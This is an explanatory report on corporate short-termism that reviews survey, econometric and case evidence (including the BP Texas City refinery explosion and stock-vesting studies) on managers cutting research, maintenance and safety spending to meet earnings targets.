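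The 80 percent figure is better known than the 55 percent figure, but it is weaker evidence of short-termism. The statement behind it doesn't mention any loss, so a manager who planned only to cut waste could agree with it, as could one who would skip the $1.0 million upkeep. The statement also groups research, advertising and maintenance together, so the answers don't show which executives would cut first. The executives in the 55 percent figure, by contrast, accepted that the delay would cost the company something.

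Far fewer executives, only 7.9 percent, agreed that their company might alter accounting assumptions, such as those behind its pension costs. Real earnings management, which means raising reported profit by changing what the firm does, has a practical advantage. One finance chief pointed out that auditors can question a company's accounting policies but can't readily challenge ordinary business decisions. Accounting fraud at the energy company Enron was also recent news, so executives may have found it easier to admit to cutting a budget than to adjusting the books.

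Executives at private companies were just as willing to cut discretionary spending. About 86 percent of them agreed with the statement, and the small difference from listed companies could be chance. Only 46 private companies took part, but their answers suggest that managers can feel this pressure even without a share price. Private companies often have to satisfy a bank, and almost 70 percent of their executives said that meeting earnings benchmarks helps them avoid breaking loan conditions, compared with 26.5 percent at listed companies.

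### The project that would cause a miss

In a second question, executives considered the choice using hypothetical figures. Their company's cost of capital was 12 percent, and near the end of the quarter it could start a project of ordinary risk that returned 16 percent. Starting the project would lower that quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, and analysts expected $1.90 a share. Executives gave the probability that their company would start the project, in steps of 20 percentage points, at each of four levels of earnings.

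| Earnings per share without the project | With the project | Average probability of going ahead | Executives who said 100% | Executives who said 40% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% | 45% | 13% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% | 18% | 34% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% | 17% | 39% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% | 19% | 45% |

The average probability that executives would take the project fell by 21 points when doing so would turn a result that met the forecast into one that missed it. In describing this result, Graham and colleagues mistakenly wrote that 59 percent of respondents would take the project. That figure is an average of probabilities, and only 18 percent of executives were certain to go ahead. Terry cites the same survey for the claim that almost half of executives would rather reject a worthwhile project than miss their target. But about a third rated the project unlikely to go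 ahead when it would cause a miss, and 13 percent rated it unlikely even when it would have left the company on target.

The lower rows surprised the researchers, who expected many executives already 50 cents short to start the project and fall another 10 cents short, since they couldn't reach the target anyway. Only 12 percent of respondents were more willing to do so at 50 cents short than at 10 cents short. Executives therefore seem to believe that the forecast matters a great deal and that each further cent below it also does some damage.

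The sacrifice in the question was small. If the project pays off after a year, $1.0 million spent on it is worth $1.036 million today (1.16 ÷ 1.12), so rejecting it costs the company $36,000. Skipping $1.0 million of upkeep costs $360,000, ten times as much. An executive who would give up the project might still pay for the upkeep.

### The 78 percent

The survey's most quoted number is the 78 percent of executives at listed companies who said their company would sacrifice some value to smooth its earnings. The researchers asked "how large a sacrifice in value" the company would make "to avoid a bumpy earnings path", and 22 percent answered none, 52 percent small, 24 percent moderate and 2 percent large.

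Tong and Zhang (2024) write in *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?* that 78 percent of executives would forgo a worthwhile project if it would cause them to miss a short-term earnings target. But the survey question was about giving up value for smoother earnings, not about projects or targets. A company can smooth its earnings without cutting investment. One executive's firm had an unexpected gain of $400 million from selling a business, and it bought financial contracts that spread the gain over the next ten quarters at $40 million per quarter. The contracts cost money, so the firm gave up value, but it didn't necessarily cancel any research. Two-thirds of the 78 percent also said the sacrifice would be "small", a word that each executive was free to interpret.

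Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal themselves exaggerated a result in the abstract of *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2004), the working-paper version of their study. They wrote that 55 percent of managers would avoid starting a "very positive" project to meet the consensus forecast, but the statement those managers had agreed with described a delay and a small sacrifice. The abstract of the published version omits the claim.

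### From answers to conduct

The interviews come closer to describing what companies did. Eighteen of the 20 executives acknowledged a trade-off between delivering this quarter's earnings and making the best long-term decisions, and several admitted making real sacrifices to hit a target. Fifteen thought every company would or should take such steps, as long as they were legal and the sacrifice wasn't too large.

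A finance chief at a research-intensive company told Graham and colleagues about the company's "investment triggers". It postponed or dropped research projects it considered worthwhile when earnings were heading below the range it had told investors to expect, and spent the surplus on research when they were heading above it. Another company would sell a patent to book the revenue, even if developing the invention itself would have earned more. A third finance chief said their company would do "band aid" maintenance for several years to protect its earnings, even when refurbishing the plant all at once would have been worth more.

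These accounts come from people who agreed to talk, and only 8.4 percent of the executives who received the e-mail answered it. Graham and colleagues found no important differences between early and late replies, which is reassuring but tells us little about the people who never replied. They also warn that surveys measure beliefs, which may not match actions, and that some executives may repeat what they learned in business school. They suspect that the true amount of cutting is higher than reported, since people are reluctant to admit that they destroy value. However, executives could also have overstated the cutting, because many of them blamed the stock market for overreacting to small misses and so had a reason to exaggerate what they sacrifice to avoid one.

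Tong and Zhang summarize several studies of what companies actually spent, including Baber, Fairfield and Haggard (1991) and Roychowdhury (2006). Both found significantly lower research spending when a normal research budget would have stopped the company from reporting a profit, or an increase in profit. Roychowdhury also argued, in a 2003 draft, that companies offer price discounts and overproduce to meet earnings targets. Overproduction raises profit because it spreads a factory's fixed costs, such as rent, over more units, and the share assigned to unsold goods isn't counted in that quarter's costs. A study that looks only at research budgets will therefore miss some of what managers do to reach a target.

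Bushee (1998) studied companies whose profits were about to fall and whose managers could prevent the fall by cutting research. Managers were less likely to cut when institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds owned a large part of the company. They were more likely to cut when those institutions traded heavily and practised momentum trading, buying shares that had been rising and selling those that had been falling. Froot and colleagues had suggested that impatient fund managers pass their concerns on to companies, but had found statistical evidence hard to find. Bushee's result provides some, though it doesn't prove that the funds caused the cuts, because fast-trading funds may prefer companies that already manage their earnings closely.

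Two other results bear on why managers cut research. Dechow and Sloan (1991) found that research spending was lower in chief executives' last years in the job. This counts against Narayanan's reputation model as a general explanation, because the model predicts little cutting by experienced managers. Stein's model predicts cuts if departing executives expect to sell their shares soon, but a simpler explanation also fits, since executives who are about to leave won't be there when the research pays off. In an experiment, Bhojraj and Libby found that managers who were about to issue new shares chose projects they believed would raise short-term earnings over projects that would bring in more total cash. Because this was an experiment, worse research ideas at companies with falling profits can't explain the result, but the managers weren't risking a real company's money.

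### Just meeting and just missing

Terry narrowed the comparison to companies whose results came very close to their forecasts. He linked forecasts, accounts and patents for around 1,500 mostly large US companies between 1990 and 2018, about 11,000 company-years. These companies accounted for about 51 percent of US research and development spending in 2018.

For each company and year, he took the actual profit, subtracted the median forecast that analysts had made at the start of the year, and divided the result by the company's assets. A forecast error of zero means that the company exactly met the forecast. He then estimated

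outcome = α + β × error + γ × error × M + δ × M + noise

where M is 1 if the company met its forecast and 0 if it missed. The equation fits one straight line to the companies just below zero and another to those just above. The number of interest is δ (delta), the gap between the two lines at zero. If profit affected research only gradually, the lines would meet there and δ would be zero. He first removed each company's own average and each year's average, so a company that always spends heavily on research, or a recession that hits everyone, doesn't create a gap.

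| Outcome | Companies that just met, compared with those that just missed (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in research spending | −4.4 | 1.6 |
| Growth in overheads, including advertising | −3.5 | 1.0 |
| Growth in spending on buildings and equipment | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| Growth in number of patents over the next four years | −23.0 | 7.2 |
| Growth in market value of those patents, relative to assets | −5.6 | 3.4 |
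| Growth in citations to those patents, relative to assets | −1.2 | 0.6 |

The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance, and a gap of less than about twice its standard error could easily be luck. The gaps in research spending, overheads and the number of patents are all well above that threshold. The patent gap is the best evidence that the companies did less research and didn't merely relabel it. The results for the patents' value and citations point the same way but are less certain.

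Spending on buildings and equipment works as a check, because cutting it hardly raises this year's profit. Terry found no clear gap in this spending, as the theory predicts. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as the one in research, so companies that just met their forecasts might have been slowing down in general.

A company needs to cut research by about this much to gain a cent per share. The company in the upkeep example is heading for a quarterly profit of $49 million. If it spends 60 percent of its profit on research, the average in Terry's sample, its research budget is about $29 million a quarter, and a 3.4 percent cut would save the missing $1.0 million. Companies can also cut research quickly. About 40 percent of US companies' internal research budgets in 2008 went on materials, specialized equipment and facilities, so they could save money without dismissing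 any scientists.

### Why this isn't a clean experiment

Researchers often use a cut-off to measure cause and effect. Students who score 49 and 51 on an exam with a pass mark of 50 are probably alike, so if the ones who passed earn more later, passing may be the reason. The method fails if students can keep appealing until they pass, because the students just above the line will then include the most persistent, who might have earned more anyway.

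Far more companies land just above their forecast than just below it, which shows that many did something to get there. Because companies can influence which side they land on, Terry warns that his gaps do not measure the effect of meeting a target. He uses them to detect manipulation. A company that cuts research for unrelated reasons will also report a higher profit, but it could land anywhere around the forecast. Such cuts would tilt the two lines without producing a jump at zero, so a jump suggests that some companies cut research because of the target.

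The gap is also an average, and the companies behind it may have behaved very differently. Suppose that without any cuts, 100 companies would have landed just above the forecast and another 100 just below. If 40 of the second group each cut research growth by 15 points to reach the forecast, the group above now has 140 companies and its average growth is 4.3 points lower. An estimate of 4.4 points could therefore come from a minority of companies making large cuts, or from nearly every company near the forecast making a small one.

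In Terry's model, stronger companies can better afford a last-minute cut, so they are overrepresented among those that just meet the forecast. The rise in share price at companies that just met may therefore partly reflect their underlying strength. The same caution applies to the differences in managers' pay and job security. (The published version of his paper puts the gap in departures at 2.8 percentage points.)

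The gap also leaves out companies that trimmed their research all year and beat the forecast comfortably, so it doesn't measure how much research the whole economy loses. More bunching doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because managers may just know more than analysts about the year's final figures and be able to adjust them precisely.

### A gain for shareholders and a loss for growth

To estimate the total effect, Terry built a model of the economy and compared it with a version in which managers face no short-term pressure. Unlike managers in the standard theory, the managers in his model would spend more on research than shareholders want if left alone, because research enlarges the company they run and brings them prestige.

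Boards respond by penalizing managers who miss the forecast. A manager considering an extra project must now take into account that it may cause a miss. In the simplest version of the model, the penalty exactly offsets the manager's enthusiasm, and the research budget falls to the level that maximizes the company's value. Analysts understand all of this when they make their forecasts, so no one is misled.

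The full version of the model adds companies of different sizes and fortunes. Profits contain random noise that managers can see and analysts can't, and managers can also adjust their accounts. Each company's research produces new products and gives other companies ideas. Several of the model's numbers, such as how strongly managers favour research, can't be observed. Terry chose them so that simulated companies matched real ones in how sales, profits, research and forecast errors move together, and in how many companies bunch at the target. In the model, heavier bunching implies stronger penalties for missing the target, which in turn imply managers who are more overenthusiastic about research.

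The pressure makes research about 2.4 percent more expensive from the manager's point of view, because each project raises the risk of a miss. As a result, the average company becomes about 1 percent more valuable, but the economy's yearly growth falls by 0.05 percentage points. If growth falls from 2 percent to 1.95 percent, output is about 2.4 percent smaller after 50 years. Welfare falls by about 1 percent, meaning households would give up roughly that share of their consumption every year to be rid of the pressure. Economists' estimates of the cost of inflation are about the same size.

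Earnings pressure helps shareholders but harms the public because a company doesn't collect all the benefits of its research. Competitors learn from its discoveries, and customers often pay less for a new product than it is worth to them. The research budget that is best for shareholders is therefore too small for the public. Managers who spend more than that partly make up the shortfall, but earnings pressure stops them.

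The gain in company value depends heavily on the assumption that managers overspend on research. Managers who cut research to support the share price would also bunch at the target, but their companies would lose value. Terry accepts that some of the pressure may come from the stock market in this way. The loss to the public is easier to believe, because under both explanations the pressure reduces research that is worth more to society than to the company. The estimates also stayed similar in direction, though not in size, when he varied the model, including in a test where private companies without overenthusiastic managers did some of the research.

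The argument that earnings pressure disciplines managers applies less well to upkeep. A manager may overspend on research because they enjoy running a large laboratory, but few get prestige from replacing worn parts. Pressure that trims an excessive research budget at one company may cut an upkeep budget that was already too small at another.

### How investors react to a research cut

If investors reward companies for meeting an earnings target however they do it, managers have a good reason to cut research. Earlier studies had found that share prices usually rise when companies announce more research spending, in one case even when the announcement came alongside disappointing earnings. But a company that is raising its research budget isn't under the same temptation as one that is about to miss a target, so Tong and Zhang looked for companies that were about to miss one.

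Tong and Zhang started with companies whose profit before research costs and taxes had fallen since the previous year, but by a small enough amount that cutting research could make up the difference. Suppose a company earned $100 million before research last year, spent $60 million on research and reported a profit of $40 million. This year it earns only $90 million before research. If it spends $60 million again, its profit drops to $30 million. If it cuts research to $50 million, it matches last year's $40 million. They compared companies that made the cut and matched last year's profit with companies that kept up their research and fell short.

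In the five days around the earnings announcement, shares of the companies that cut research did significantly worse than shares of those that didn't, even though the companies that cut reported better profits. The difference remained after allowing for other influences on returns. It appeared only at companies with sophisticated investors, who are presumably better at noticing how a company reached its profit figure. It was weaker at companies that had been investing too much, where a cut was more likely to remove waste. That pattern suggests that investors were judging the research itself and weren't simply reacting to any fall in spending.

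Bhojraj and colleagues had found the opposite in the short run. In their study, companies that beat forecasts by cutting spending or adjusting their accounts did better at first and worse later. Tong and Zhang argue that the earlier study identified short-termism poorly. It treated a company as suspect if its research spending grew less than the median, so if the median growth was 10 percent, a company that raised its research budget by 8 percent was suspect. It also combined research with advertising and accounting adjustments, so a suspect company might have met its target without cutting research.

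Their own measure has a weakness too. They used last year's profit as the target because analysts' forecasts change from month to month and rarely include research spending. In the 2003 survey, 85.1 percent of executives called the same quarter of the previous year an important benchmark, against 73.5 percent for the analysts' forecast. But a company can match last year's profit and still miss the analysts' forecast, and investors may then mark down its shares.

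A fall in the share price may also reflect bad news about the research rather than punishment for cutting it. A company may cut research because its best project has failed, and investors would lower their valuation when they learned of the failure. Companies that keep spending through a bad year may be those with the most promising research. The stronger reaction among sophisticated investors also fits this explanation.

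The result is compatible with the evidence that shares do better when a company just meets its forecast. Most companies that meet a forecast probably didn't cut research to do it, and investors can see total research spending in the accounts of those that did. If cutting visible research doesn't help the share price, the pressure should fall more heavily on spending that investors can't see, such as upkeep, as Stein's model predicts.

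Tong and Zhang's result fits less comfortably with Terry's model. If pressure from earnings targets mostly trims excess research, investors should welcome the cuts, but Tong and Zhang found the mildest reaction, not a rise, where that explanation is most plausible. The two findings don't flatly contradict each other, because a board may gain from holding its manager to a target over many years even if the manager cuts the wrong projects in a tight year. Terry's model includes such badly chosen cuts, and its 1 percent gain is net of them.

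### Bonuses for cutting

Managers who expect the share price to fall after a research cut need some other reason to make one. After controlling for other influences on pay, Tong and Zhang found that chief executives who cut research received significantly higher annual bonuses, and higher total pay, than those who didn't. They suggest that boards unintentionally reward these cuts when they tie bonuses to earnings, because no contract can list in advance every cut a manager shouldn't make.

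Executives in the survey had played down the bonus motive. Asked why their companies try to meet earnings benchmarks, 82.2 percent agreed that doing so supports the share price, while 40.1 percent agreed that it helps employees earn bonuses and 30.3 percent disagreed. In interviews, executives said that companies often set internal bonus targets above the analysts' forecast, so meeting the forecast doesn't guarantee a payout. Graham and colleagues recognized that people may be more willing to admit to caring about the share price than about their own bonus.

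The pay figures don't show that chief executives cut research to raise their bonuses, because a bonus tied to profit will be higher at a company that protected its profit, whatever the reason for the cut. Some may have cut research because a project looked poor, and received the larger bonus as a side effect. A stronger test would check whether research budgets changed after companies changed their bonus formulas for reasons unrelated to research.

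## Maintenance, safety and customer goodwill

Stein's model predicts that managers under pressure will cut hidden spending such as maintenance first. Most executives told Graham and colleagues that they would cut "discretionary spending", which included maintenance. But companies rarely publish what they spend on maintenance, so researchers can't compare it between firms that met earnings forecasts and firms that missed them, as Terry did for research spending. Instead, they look for consequences of neglect that others have recorded, such as injuries and pollution.

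This evidence is much thinner than the evidence on research. It can show that accidents rise in years when companies narrowly beat a forecast, but it can't easily show whether managers cut maintenance, pushed staff harder or did something else. The main result on injuries comes from one study, and the result on customers comes from a heavily revised working paper.

### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

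*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) matched company earnings to injury records that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration compiled for individual shops and factories from 2002 to 2011. The records cover injuries and illnesses serious enough to need time off work or professional medical care. The study left out financial firms and regulated industries. Caskey and Ozel put the sample at 868 companies and 35,350 establishment-years in an article reposted by the blog Metroforensics (2017). An establishment-year is one shop or factory in one year.

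About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat their forecasts, against one in 27 at companies that missed or comfortably beat them, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts to meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. At a plant with 1,000 workers, that means about 42 injured workers a year instead of 37. After Caskey and Ozel controlled for other factors, the injury rate was still 5 to 15 percent higher at companies that met or just beat their forecasts.

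Strong demand does not seem to explain the result. It may cause more accidents by keeping factories busy, and it also helps companies reach their forecasts. But if it were the explanation, companies that beat their forecasts easily should have the most injuries, and they belong to the group with fewer.

Caskey and Ozel looked for the cause in company spending and workers' output, and summarized their findings in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). At companies that just met their forecasts, injuries were more common where managers had cut discretionary spending, which may have included safety training and supervision. Injuries were also more common where each employee produced more, which suggests that people were working faster or longer. The spending cuts resemble skipped maintenance, while the higher output is closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's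 plant manager, who neglects maintenance to produce more. Neither measure isolates safety spending.

The link was weaker in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries add more to a company's workers' compensation costs, and at companies with large government contracts, since governments often restrict bids from firms with poor safety records. In these settings an injury is more likely to have consequences that managers notice, so a manager who weighs costs as Stein's does would take fewer risks. Caskey and Ozel think that managers and workers lose sight of safety while chasing a financial target, and that these consequences remind them of it. The injury figures fit both explanations. A reminder may be enough if managers have lost sight of safety, but if they are weighing costs, their incentives have to change.

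*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies with more analysts following them have lower injury rates, especially where internal governance is weak or few workers belong to unions. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety on their calls with investors. Analysts may make a company safer in most years and still tempt its managers to cut corners in a year when earnings are a cent short of forecasts. But the finding is evidence against the simple idea that attention from Wall Street is bad for workers.

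### Pollution

Pollution controls, such as the wet scrubbers that remove toxic gas from factory exhaust, cost money to run, and a plant can sometimes turn them off and on again. US plants must report their yearly releases of several hundred toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. Across 559 companies between 1994 and 2018, these releases were about 15 percent higher in years when a company met its earnings forecast or beat it by up to two cents a share. Releases didn't rise in years when companies beat their forecasts by more than that. Production didn't rise unusually in the years when companies met or narrowly beat their forecasts, so weaker pollution controls are a likely cause of the higher releases.

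Lead and ozone were exceptions, with no clear increase. Regulators monitor both in the air in real time, so a plant that released more would be more likely to get caught. This fits the prediction that managers cut first where the cuts are least likely to be noticed. More surprisingly, companies with good environmental ratings increased their releases the most, perhaps because their clean records let them pollute more before regulators or customers objected.

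*Gone with the wind*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, examines sulfur dioxide emissions from Chinese plants between 2003 and 2012. Companies under earnings pressure had higher emissions intensity, especially where monitoring and enforcement were weak. The increase came from companies controlled by the central government, which local environmental officials may struggle to discipline. Private companies didn't emit more when they met their forecasts, so this evidence at best partly supports a general effect.

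Extra pollution also isn't necessarily short-termism. A company that turns off a scrubber may lose nothing later if nobody traces the pollution, because its neighbours bear the harm, whereas skipping the upkeep in the worked example makes the company itself less valuable. The emissions studies suggest that earnings targets change how managers run their plants, but they don't show that shareholders end up poorer. Injuries can harm both workers and the company. Workers bear much of the harm, but the company may later face higher wage demands and find it harder to recruit.

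### Prices and customers

A company can neglect its customers as well as its machines, for instance by overcharging them, as Stein suggested. Economists measure this with the markup, the price divided by the cost of producing one more unit. A product that costs $10 to make and sells for $12.50 has a markup of 1.25. Raising the price to $12.75 immediately adds 25 cents of profit to every sale, while the customers it annoys may take a year or two to leave.

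Errico, Lavia and Pollio (2025), in *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effects of Short-Termism*, applied Terry's test to about 2,200 US companies from 1990 to 2019. Markups grew 1.36 percentage points faster (standard error 0.63) at companies that just met their forecasts than at those that just missed. That gap is about a quarter of the typical yearly change in a markup, which was about 5.3 percent in either direction.

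They also measured how chief executives felt about their future customer base, using software that sorts sentences from earnings calls by topic and as positive or negative. Over the following two years, the measure fell by almost 10 percent at companies that had just met their forecasts, compared with those that had just missed. The standard error was 3.9, and the sample had only 1,770 observations, against almost 15,000 for markups. A chief executive's tone is also a poor measure of how many customers left.

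Errico and colleagues describe these results as motivating evidence and, like Terry, don't claim to measure cause and effect. They don't observe prices directly but estimate markups from each company's sales and cost of goods sold. The estimate rises if the company raises list prices, offers fewer discounts or sells more of its most profitable products. It also rises if the company shifts costs into another year, for example by overproducing.

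An earlier draft, *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effect of Short-Termism* (Errico, Lavia and Pollio, 2023), used quarterly results and found a smaller but more precisely estimated gap of 0.8 points. Sales grew faster at the companies that just met their forecasts, and costs didn't fall, so higher prices are a more plausible explanation than cheaper production.

Both drafts estimate the effect on the whole economy with a model based on Terry's, except that the overenthusiastic managers set prices too low instead of overspending on research. Earnings targets push prices back up. In the 2023 draft, the targets raise markups by 8 percent and lower consumers' welfare by 4 percent. In the 2025 draft, they raise markups by only 0.2 percent, and consumers gain slightly because households receive the extra profits as income. The estimated effect on consumers is weak evidence because it changed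 sign between drafts. The gap in markups at the forecast is more trustworthy because it appears in both.

### The Texas City refinery

One accident can't show how common neglect is, but its investigators can read internal budgets and e-mails. On March 23, 2005, explosions and fires at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people, injured 180 and caused losses of more than $1.5 billion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews for its official investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

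Workers were restarting a distillation tower after a maintenance shutdown. They pumped in flammable liquid for over three hours without letting any out, while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a vent stack of 1950s design and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. Managers had known before the restart that the level instrument, a backup gauge and a pressure valve were malfunctioning, but the refinery hadn't repaired them. The Board also blamed operator fatigue, poor training and office trailers placed close to the unit.

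An internal BP review in 2002 found that maintenance spending at the Texas City refinery had fallen 41 percent during the 1990s, and linked the plant's poor condition to those cuts. BP took over the refinery in its 1999 merger with Amoco, and that year its chief executive told business units to reduce their cash costs by at least 25 percent from 1998 levels by 2001. The head of one refinery thought this unsafe and refused to do it in full, but Texas City cut its fixed costs by 23 percent in a year. In late 2004 BP's refining managers asked for another 25 percent cut for 2005, and the head of Texas City got less than half of it restored. Texas City had just earned over $1 billion, more than any other BP refinery.

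Maintenance spending rose 33 percent in 2003 and 2004, but a significant part of the increase paid for breakdowns. In March 2004 a furnace pipe burst and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. An inspector had recommended examining that piping the year before, but nobody did. Workers later found the pipe was thinning, but the refinery restarted the unit without repairing it. So even a published maintenance budget would be a confusing guide to neglect, because neglect lowers spending at first and raises it later. If the company in the worked example recorded its breakdown costs as maintenance, it would report $1.0 million less maintenance this year and $1.5 million more next year.

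The refinery's bonus scheme weighted cost at 50 percent and safety at 10 percent. In 2003 and 2004 its only safety measure was the injury rate, which is a poor measure of explosion risk. In July 2004 managers reported their best injury rate ever, but three workers died in accidents at the site that year. The refinery also tracked whether staff completed the repairs and other actions that prevent major accidents, but it removed this measure from the bonus formula in 2003. The completion rate fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts such a fall, although the refinery was changing in many other ways at the time. The low injury rate also suggests that the records Caskey and Ozel used could miss the rarest and worst results of neglect.

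The worked example treats the breakdown as certain, which makes skipping upkeep look riskier for a manager than it often is. Suppose instead the $1.0 million of upkeep removes a 3 percent chance of a $50 million accident next year. The average loss is still $1.5 million, so the upkeep is worth as much as before. But about 97 of every 100 managers who skip it will see no accident, and their results will look better than those of managers who paid for it. The refinery's process safety manager warned colleagues in 2004 that major accidents were easy to ignore because they were infrequent. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees there reported that managers found it more acceptable to avoid maintenance costs because "the consequences might occur later, on someone else's watch."

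Those findings don't show that BP cut maintenance to meet a quarterly forecast. The cuts the Board describes came from annual budgets, the cost target after the merger and comparisons with competitors. An industry benchmarking firm, Solomon Associates, had found that Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar refineries, and in 2004 the refinery's managers aimed to close the gap by cutting maintenance spending 25 percent. A private company with no share price could have made the same decision. The Board traced the pressure to BP's senior executives, which leaves open whether investors' expectations were driving them.

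BP disputed even the finding about budgets. A spokesman pointed out that the company's own inquiry hadn't identified funding decisions as a root cause, EHS Today's *CSB* reported. An independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found no evidence that BP had intentionally scrimped on safety to cut costs, according to CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007). The panel did conclude that BP "tended to have a short-term focus in its U.S. refining operations," as quoted by CBS News. Its remit didn't include the causes of the explosion, and its finding about intent is compatible with the Board's account, because an executive can order a 25 percent cut without knowing which repairs it will cancel. BP's 2002 review found that the budget cuts had been made without considering the refinery's specific maintenance needs.

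More maintenance spending might not have prevented the explosion. A 2002 study recommended an extra $235 million, but most of it was for infrastructure such as storage tanks and docks, and the explosion happened in a processing unit. A smaller decision that year was more closely connected to the disaster. BP engineers proposed connecting the unit's vent system to a flare, which safely burns off escaping vapour, but the refinery chose a cheaper option.

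## How the timing of executives' pay changes investment

At Texas City, managers earned yearly bonuses that rewarded low costs. Listed companies also pay their top executives in shares and in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and usually make the executives wait several years before they can sell. In January 2026 the CFA Institute, a professional association for investment analysts, surveyed its members, and 85 percent of respondents said incentives and pay structures influence long-term decisions significantly more than a 90-day change in how often companies report. The survey measured opinions, but researchers have also tested whether the timing of pay changes what companies invest.

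### Why a vesting date matters

A company that grants its chief executive 90,000 shares might release 30,000 of them a year for three years, a process called vesting. Until a share vests, the executive can't sell it and normally loses it by leaving the company. Options can vest in the same way. Suppose an option lets the executive buy a share for $40, the price on the day of the grant. If the share price is $50 when the option vests, the executive can buy at $40, sell at $50 and keep $10.

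Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, give several reasons why executives often sell shares once they vest, though they don't have to. Many have much of their wealth in one company and want to spread the risk. Companies often require executives to own a minimum amount of stock and usually count only vested shares towards it, so each newly vested batch lets the executive sell some. Executives also owe income tax on shares when they vest, and may sell some to pay it.

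In Stein's model, a vesting date raises π, the fraction of their shares that managers sell at today's price. If the manager in the upkeep example has no shares to sell this year, the hurdle rate is 10 percent and the manager does the upkeep. If a fifth of the manager's shares vest next year and the manager sells them, that year's hurdle rate rises to 175 percent and the manager skips an identical repair.

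Researchers can't test whether the timing of pay changes investment just by comparing executives who sell a lot of stock with those who sell little, because an executive who knows the business is weakening may both sell shares and cancel projects. Vesting dates are more useful because companies mostly set them when they grant the stock, years before anyone knows how the business will be doing when the shares vest.

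### Dates fixed years earlier

Edmans and colleagues used a 2006 disclosure rule that made US companies list each executive's grants individually. From these lists they estimated how much stock vested for each chief executive in each quarter from 2006 to 2010, for a total of 26,724 observations. Nothing vested in 62 percent of the quarters. In the others, an average of about $2.1 million vested, counting each option as a fraction of a share based on how much its value changes with the share price.

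They compared each company with itself at different times, allowing for its growth prospects, its finances and the rest of the chief executive's pay. When the amount vesting was one standard deviation higher, the chief executive sold about $140,000 more stock that quarter, or 16 percent of the average. Growth in research and capital spending was also lower by 0.2 percent of the company's assets at an annual rate. For the median company that is $1.8 million a year, or 11 percent of the average investment rate. The link was weaker for the level of spending than for its growth, perhaps because a manager can put off new hires and projects more easily than cancel existing ones.

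Boards might have scheduled shares to vest when they expected good projects to run out, but they would have had to predict this to the quarter, years ahead. Edmans and colleagues found the same result when they counted only grants that were at least two years old. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because some shares vest only when profit reaches a set level, and cutting research can help a company reach it. The result also held when they excluded grants with such conditions.

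It is harder to rule out that the chief executives were cutting waste. Cutting waste should also have improved other measures of efficiency, but Edmans and colleagues found no change in sales growth or in operating costs relative to sales. Some of the investment also returned over the next three quarters, though not consistently on every measure, and managers have little reason to revive wasteful projects. Edmans and colleagues accept that this evidence is indirect. The rebound also suggests that many of the cuts were delays, which may cost shareholders little, as when a company replaces worn parts three months late but before they fail.

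The cuts were concentrated at companies where institutions such as pension funds owned relatively little of the stock. Where they owned more, the estimated effect was about a sixth as large and could have been zero. This fits Stein's model, because institutions have more reason than small shareholders to study the business behind the latest earnings.

Chief executives also seem to have sold shares at good moments. In quarters when more of their stock vested, companies issued more upbeat earnings guidance, which lifted the share price by 2.5 percent on average. Companies were also about 4 percentage points more likely in those quarters to beat the analysts' forecast by up to one cent (the usual rate was 11.1 percent), but no more likely to beat it by a wider margin. Edmans and colleagues estimate that selling soon after good guidance earned the average chief executive an extra $24,000.

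That is a small sum for a chief executive, but they may lose even less by skipping upkeep. Suppose the company in the worked example is worth $4 billion, and its chief executive has $2.1 million of stock vesting this quarter and $5.7 million vesting later, which are typical amounts in the study. Skipping the upkeep makes the company $0.36 million less valuable, so the chief executive loses about $500 on the unvested stock. If meeting the forecast raises the share price by 1 percent, as Payne and Thomas's estimates suggest, the chief executive gains $21,000 on the vesting stock. Even a chief executive who held another $50 million of stock and never sold it would lose only $4,500 more. Unvested stock gives executives a strong reason to avoid decisions that endanger the whole company, but only a weak reason to avoid small cuts.

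### A rule that freed executives to sell

In the early 2000s most US companies didn't count options as a cost. A new accounting standard, FAS 123-R, adopted in December 2004, required them to subtract the value of options from profit, including options granted earlier that hadn't yet vested. Companies could avoid most or all of the charge on these older options by letting them vest early, before the standard took effect. *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (Ladika and Sautner, 2020) examines what happened next at the hundreds of companies that did this. The accounting savings averaged 23 percent of profit (Sautner, 2016, *Do top executives behave myopically?*). The boards had weakened a protection against short-term thinking in order to report higher earnings.

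The standard applied from each company's first financial year starting after June 15, 2005. A company whose year ended on June 30 had to comply in July 2005, while one whose year ended on May 31 had until June 2006. Most companies had chosen their year-ends long before, so the deadline had little to do with their prospects. Companies with the earlier deadline were much more likely to speed up option vesting in 2005, and the others were more likely to do so in 2006. The study tested whether each group cut investment in the year its options vested early.

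Ladika and Sautner studied 723 companies that sped up the vesting of executives' stock options. They report that chief executives' incentives from unvested stock and options fell by 78 percent. Total investment fell by $14 million at the median company, with cuts to both research and capital spending. Soon afterwards, these companies reported higher earnings and beat forecasts more often, and their share prices rose temporarily. Over the following year, their chief executives exercised 65 percent more options and sold most of the resulting shares.

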